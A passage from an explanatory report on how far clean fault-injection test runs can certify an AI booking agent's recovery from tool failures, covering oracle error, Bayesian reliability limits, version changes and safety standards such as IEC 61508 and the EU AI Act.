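Mistakes by the oracle can matter much more than sampling error. After 598 clean runs, the airline can say that the agent's rate of *detected* failures is below 0.5%. If the oracle detects 80% of failures, the bound on actual failures is about 0.6%. If it detects only 9%, as the SSCBench judge did when no evidence contradicted the tool, the bound is about 5.6%. The airline also can't guarantee 99% recovery if more than 1% of real tool failures are of kinds it never injected.

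*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that the meaning of a clean record can also depend on what happens between attempts. It studies tests of whether an agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. The tester starts the agent just before each milestone, and the record is clean if the agent never reaches any of them. Suppose the agent fails ten times at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record limits the chance of completing the whole task to 1% over at least 169 attempts, at 97.5% confidence. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that limit over only 10 attempts.

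Both figures assume that the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test can't check this, and it isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. The airline needs a similar assumption, because recovery rates from fresh tasks give an upper limit on real failures only if the agent does no worse after a long conversation or in the middle of an outage.

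### Can testing show very high reliability?

Safety engineers have argued about the limits of such tests since the early 1990s. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight computer that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, on average before failing. With 10,000 computers running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be about 114 years.

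Fixing bugs during the test doesn't solve the problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure rates of six programs as programmers removed one bug after another. To reach the target, programmers would have to remove between 9 and 58 bugs, depending on the program. Finding just the last of these would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause a failure.

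They allowed one exception, for a system that rarely receives inputs but that engineers can test quickly. If a real input arrives once a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same target would need about 16 days of testing. They thought this exception was of little use for flight computers, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It fits tool failures better, because a tester can inject as many failures in an hour as an agent might meet in a year. At five minutes a run, 2,995 runs would take ten parallel copies of the agent about 25 hours. Testing a claim of one failure in a million would take 1,000 copies about ten days, which is expensive but possible.

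At that level, however, other difficulties matter more than the number of runs. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts about the test equipment and the oracle then become more important. More runs also can't make up for fault types that the tests leave out.

The original paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), uses Bayesian statistics, which combine test results with earlier beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini found that if an observer with no earlier beliefs sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure, they should expect an even chance that it fails within the next 1,000. For the airline, 1,000 successful recoveries in a row would similarly give about even odds that the next 1,000 all succeed. An observer can conclude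 much more than this only by starting with strong beliefs. For example, a 1,000-hour test can support a median of a million hours before failure only if the observer already believed that figure before the test.

Using two different systems doesn't get around the limit either. If two agents each fail on 1% of tool failures and the airline needs only one of them to succeed, the combined failure rate is one in 10,000 only if the agents fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separately written programs failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are hard for both programs, so if one fails on an input, the other is more likely to fail on it too.

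A proof can help more if its assumptions hold. According to *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), showing a failure rate of one in a billion by random testing alone takes about three billion clean runs. If a proof covers all but a fraction w of the cases, the number of runs needed is multiplied by about w. Suppose the airline could prove that its harness correctly resolves 90% of tool failures. To show 99.9% recovery overall, it would then need to show only 99% recovery on the remaining tenth, which takes 299 clean runs instead of 2,995. Those runs must come from the cases the proof leaves out, and the airline has to know that those cases make up no more than a tenth of tool failures.

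The limit that Littlewood and Strigini describe depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it, and it changes as methods improve. People often cite them as having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000, but the two reject this reading in the 2011 article. Their argument seems to apply to agents in the same way. It rules out a certificate for 99.9999% recovery that rests on clean runs alone, but not one for 99% recovery.

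### Why a long clean record can lower confidence

Few assessors could justify a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of prior belief, such as "90% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leaves the assessor least confident after the test.

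Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use this method for an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. In their examples, the target is one failure in 10,000, the figure for a backup safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The assessor allows a 5% chance that test results are positively correlated, so that successes tend to cluster. As clean runs accumulate, the assessor's confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

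A simplified example shows why. Suppose the airline starts with three possibilities. There is an 80% chance that its agent is good and mishandles one tool failure in 1,000, a 15% chance that the agent is bad and mishandles one in 20, and a 5% chance that the agent is bad and the oracle is broken, so every run looks clean.

| Clean runs so far | Probability that the agent is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
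| 100 | 93% |
| 1,000 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 44% |

The first 100 clean runs almost rule out a bad agent with a working oracle. After that, more clean runs start to suggest that the oracle is broken, because a broken oracle passes every run, while even a good agent has only a 5% chance of 3,000 clean runs.

The fall to zero is a worst case that assumes the assessor never investigates the doubt. Salako and Zhao tell assessors to rule out problems that could make an unreliable system look reliable, such as tests that are too easy. The airline could give its oracle some runs known to be failures, such as a booking with two fees, and check that the oracle flags them. It could also test a deliberately weakened agent. If that agent passes too, the scenarios are too easy. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) extends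 the method to the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure.

### What survives a new version?

All these calculations assume that the agent stays the same. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even a bug fix breaks this assumption, because the fix may introduce a worse bug, with no limit on how much worse. Engineers can regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

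An agent can change in more ways than ordinary software. Zhao's list includes the model's weights, its instructions, its text-generation settings, the documents it can retrieve, filters, stored replies and how requests are routed. Zhao separates these from changes in how people use the service and in how testers judge it, because each affects a different part of the evidence. For the airline, this suggests the following.

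| What changes | What the airline has to redo |
|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | Every run that measures the model's recovery, but not proofs about the harness that hold for any request |
| The harness | Tests and proofs of the harness, and the recovery runs |
| One tool's error messages | Recovery runs that involve that tool |
| The mix of tool failures | Only the weights, if the test included every kind and the agent handles each as before |
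| The oracle | The scoring, if the saved runs contain enough detail |

A short test of a new version is not enough by itself to carry over the old certificate. Suppose the old version passed 2,995 runs, which supports 99.9% recovery, and the new one passes 299, which alone supports only 99%. To claim 99.9%, the airline needs a reason to believe that the new version recovers at least as well as the old one. Salako and Zhao mention methods of conservative Bayesian inference for such "improvement" arguments, but these methods require evidence of improvement. An engineer who has changed one line of the harness may have some, while a customer whose provider has replaced the model usually has only the new test.

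A good record with earlier versions helps only a little. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts so far, someone with no other information should give the next attempt a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2). If four versions in a row have met the airline's target, the fifth has a five-in-six chance of meeting it. Even this assumes that the fifth version resembles the other four, and software similarity has no accepted measure.

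Moving an unchanged agent to a new setting causes a similar problem. In *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, Schäbe and Braband (2015) discuss makers who want to use a product's good service record as evidence in a new environment. They note that recent approaches, which are based on elementary probability, place very restrictive requirements on the system. The airline would face the same difficulty if it wanted to use an agent's good record of changing short-haul bookings as evidence that the agent could handle group travel.

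A certificate therefore needs an expiry date and a list of changes that would end it sooner. Zhao gives the example of a customer-support system that answers billing disputes. The operator accepts a version only if the 95% upper bound on serious failures is below 2.5% per conversation. That decision holds for a stated period, provided any changes stay within stated limits. Meeting the bound would take 119 independent test conversations with no serious failures. A test that small can be repeated for every new model, which may be more useful than a stricter certificate that is out of date within weeks.

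### What do safety standards accept?

Established safety standards use fault injection mostly to check that protective mechanisms work. For example, Natella and colleagues note that ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, recommends it as one of several ways to test automotive software. An engineer might corrupt a sensor reading and confirm that the software notices and switches to a safe state. For hardware, the results can also support a claim about the share of faults a mechanism catches. Neither use gives an overall failure rate for the car's software.

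IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems, treats injection in much the same way. Engineers insert faults to confirm that the system detects them, particularly when the design relies on detecting a large share of hardware faults. The standard does set numerical targets, and at its second-highest level, a safety function that acts only occasionally must fail less than once in 1,000 demands. For software, an annex includes a simple statistical model based on failure-free operation. Under that model, the rule of three gives about 3,000 failure-free demands to meet the target. Those demands must represent real use, so a set of faults chosen for their difficulty would not count.

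Most software developers instead follow the practices that the standard recommends for each level. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still couldn't agree on what following them implies about a system's reliability. The civil aviation standards they discussed in 1993 set no numerical requirement for software errors, because no available method could support one with enough confidence.

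The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has studied fault injection as a way to estimate coverage, which analysts can then put into a model of the whole plant's risk. *Development of a Fault Injection-Based Dependability Assessment Methodology for Digital I&C Systems* (2012) describes a method that University of Virginia researchers developed for the NRC. The method is for the digital systems that shut down a reactor, and the researchers applied it to two commercial systems. Code for detecting and handling faults made up as much as 40% to 50% of the software in these systems, although it rarely runs in normal operation.

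The researchers qualified this number by noting that a reliability estimate needs both the likelihood of faults and their consequences, and that injection mainly helps with the consequences. They described the method as part of a larger review, not a replacement for existing procedures. The research was meant to inform future guidance and didn't create a duty to inject faults.

A separate NRC study, *Identification and Analysis of Failure Modes in Digital Instrumentation and Controls (DI&C)*, compared eleven sets of ways in which digital safety systems can fail and combined them into one list. The study concluded that a particular system might fail in ways missing from the list, and might never fail in some of the ways on it. It considered the list useful for design but possibly unsuitable for determining how safe a system is. A standard list of tool failures for agents would be a weak basis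 for a safety decision for the same reasons.

Jeffrey Voas's scheme for certifying bought-in software is the closest match to the airline's situation, because the buyer often can't see inside a component, just as the airline can't see inside another company's booking service. According to Natella and colleagues, the scheme injects errors at the component's interface to find out whether the rest of the system survives them. Voas combined this with ordinary testing of the component and trial operation of the whole system. The buyer learns from injection what would happen if the component failed, but not how often it will fail. An airline could use the same approach to decide which tools its agent can safely depend on.

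### Do rules for AI require tool-failure tests?

The main general frameworks for AI call for reliability or robustness but don't specify a fault-injection test. The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to show that a system is valid and reliable, document the limits of that evidence, and check that the system can fail safely. Injecting a timeout would be a reasonable way to check for safe failure, but the framework doesn't prescribe it. Companies can be certified under the ISO/IEC 42001 standard, but the certificate covers their processes for managing AI systems and doesn't include a recovery rate for an agent.

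Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer. It requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. False confirmations from a booking tool fit this description. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as possible solutions, but it sets no minimum recovery rate and doesn't require fault injection. A provider could offer injection results as evidence of resilience, but would have to justify the choice of faults and the number of runs.

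The duty also covers only high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess people's credit. An agent that changes flight bookings doesn't obviously fit any of the Act's high-risk categories, so the airline in the example could probably deploy it without meeting Article 15.
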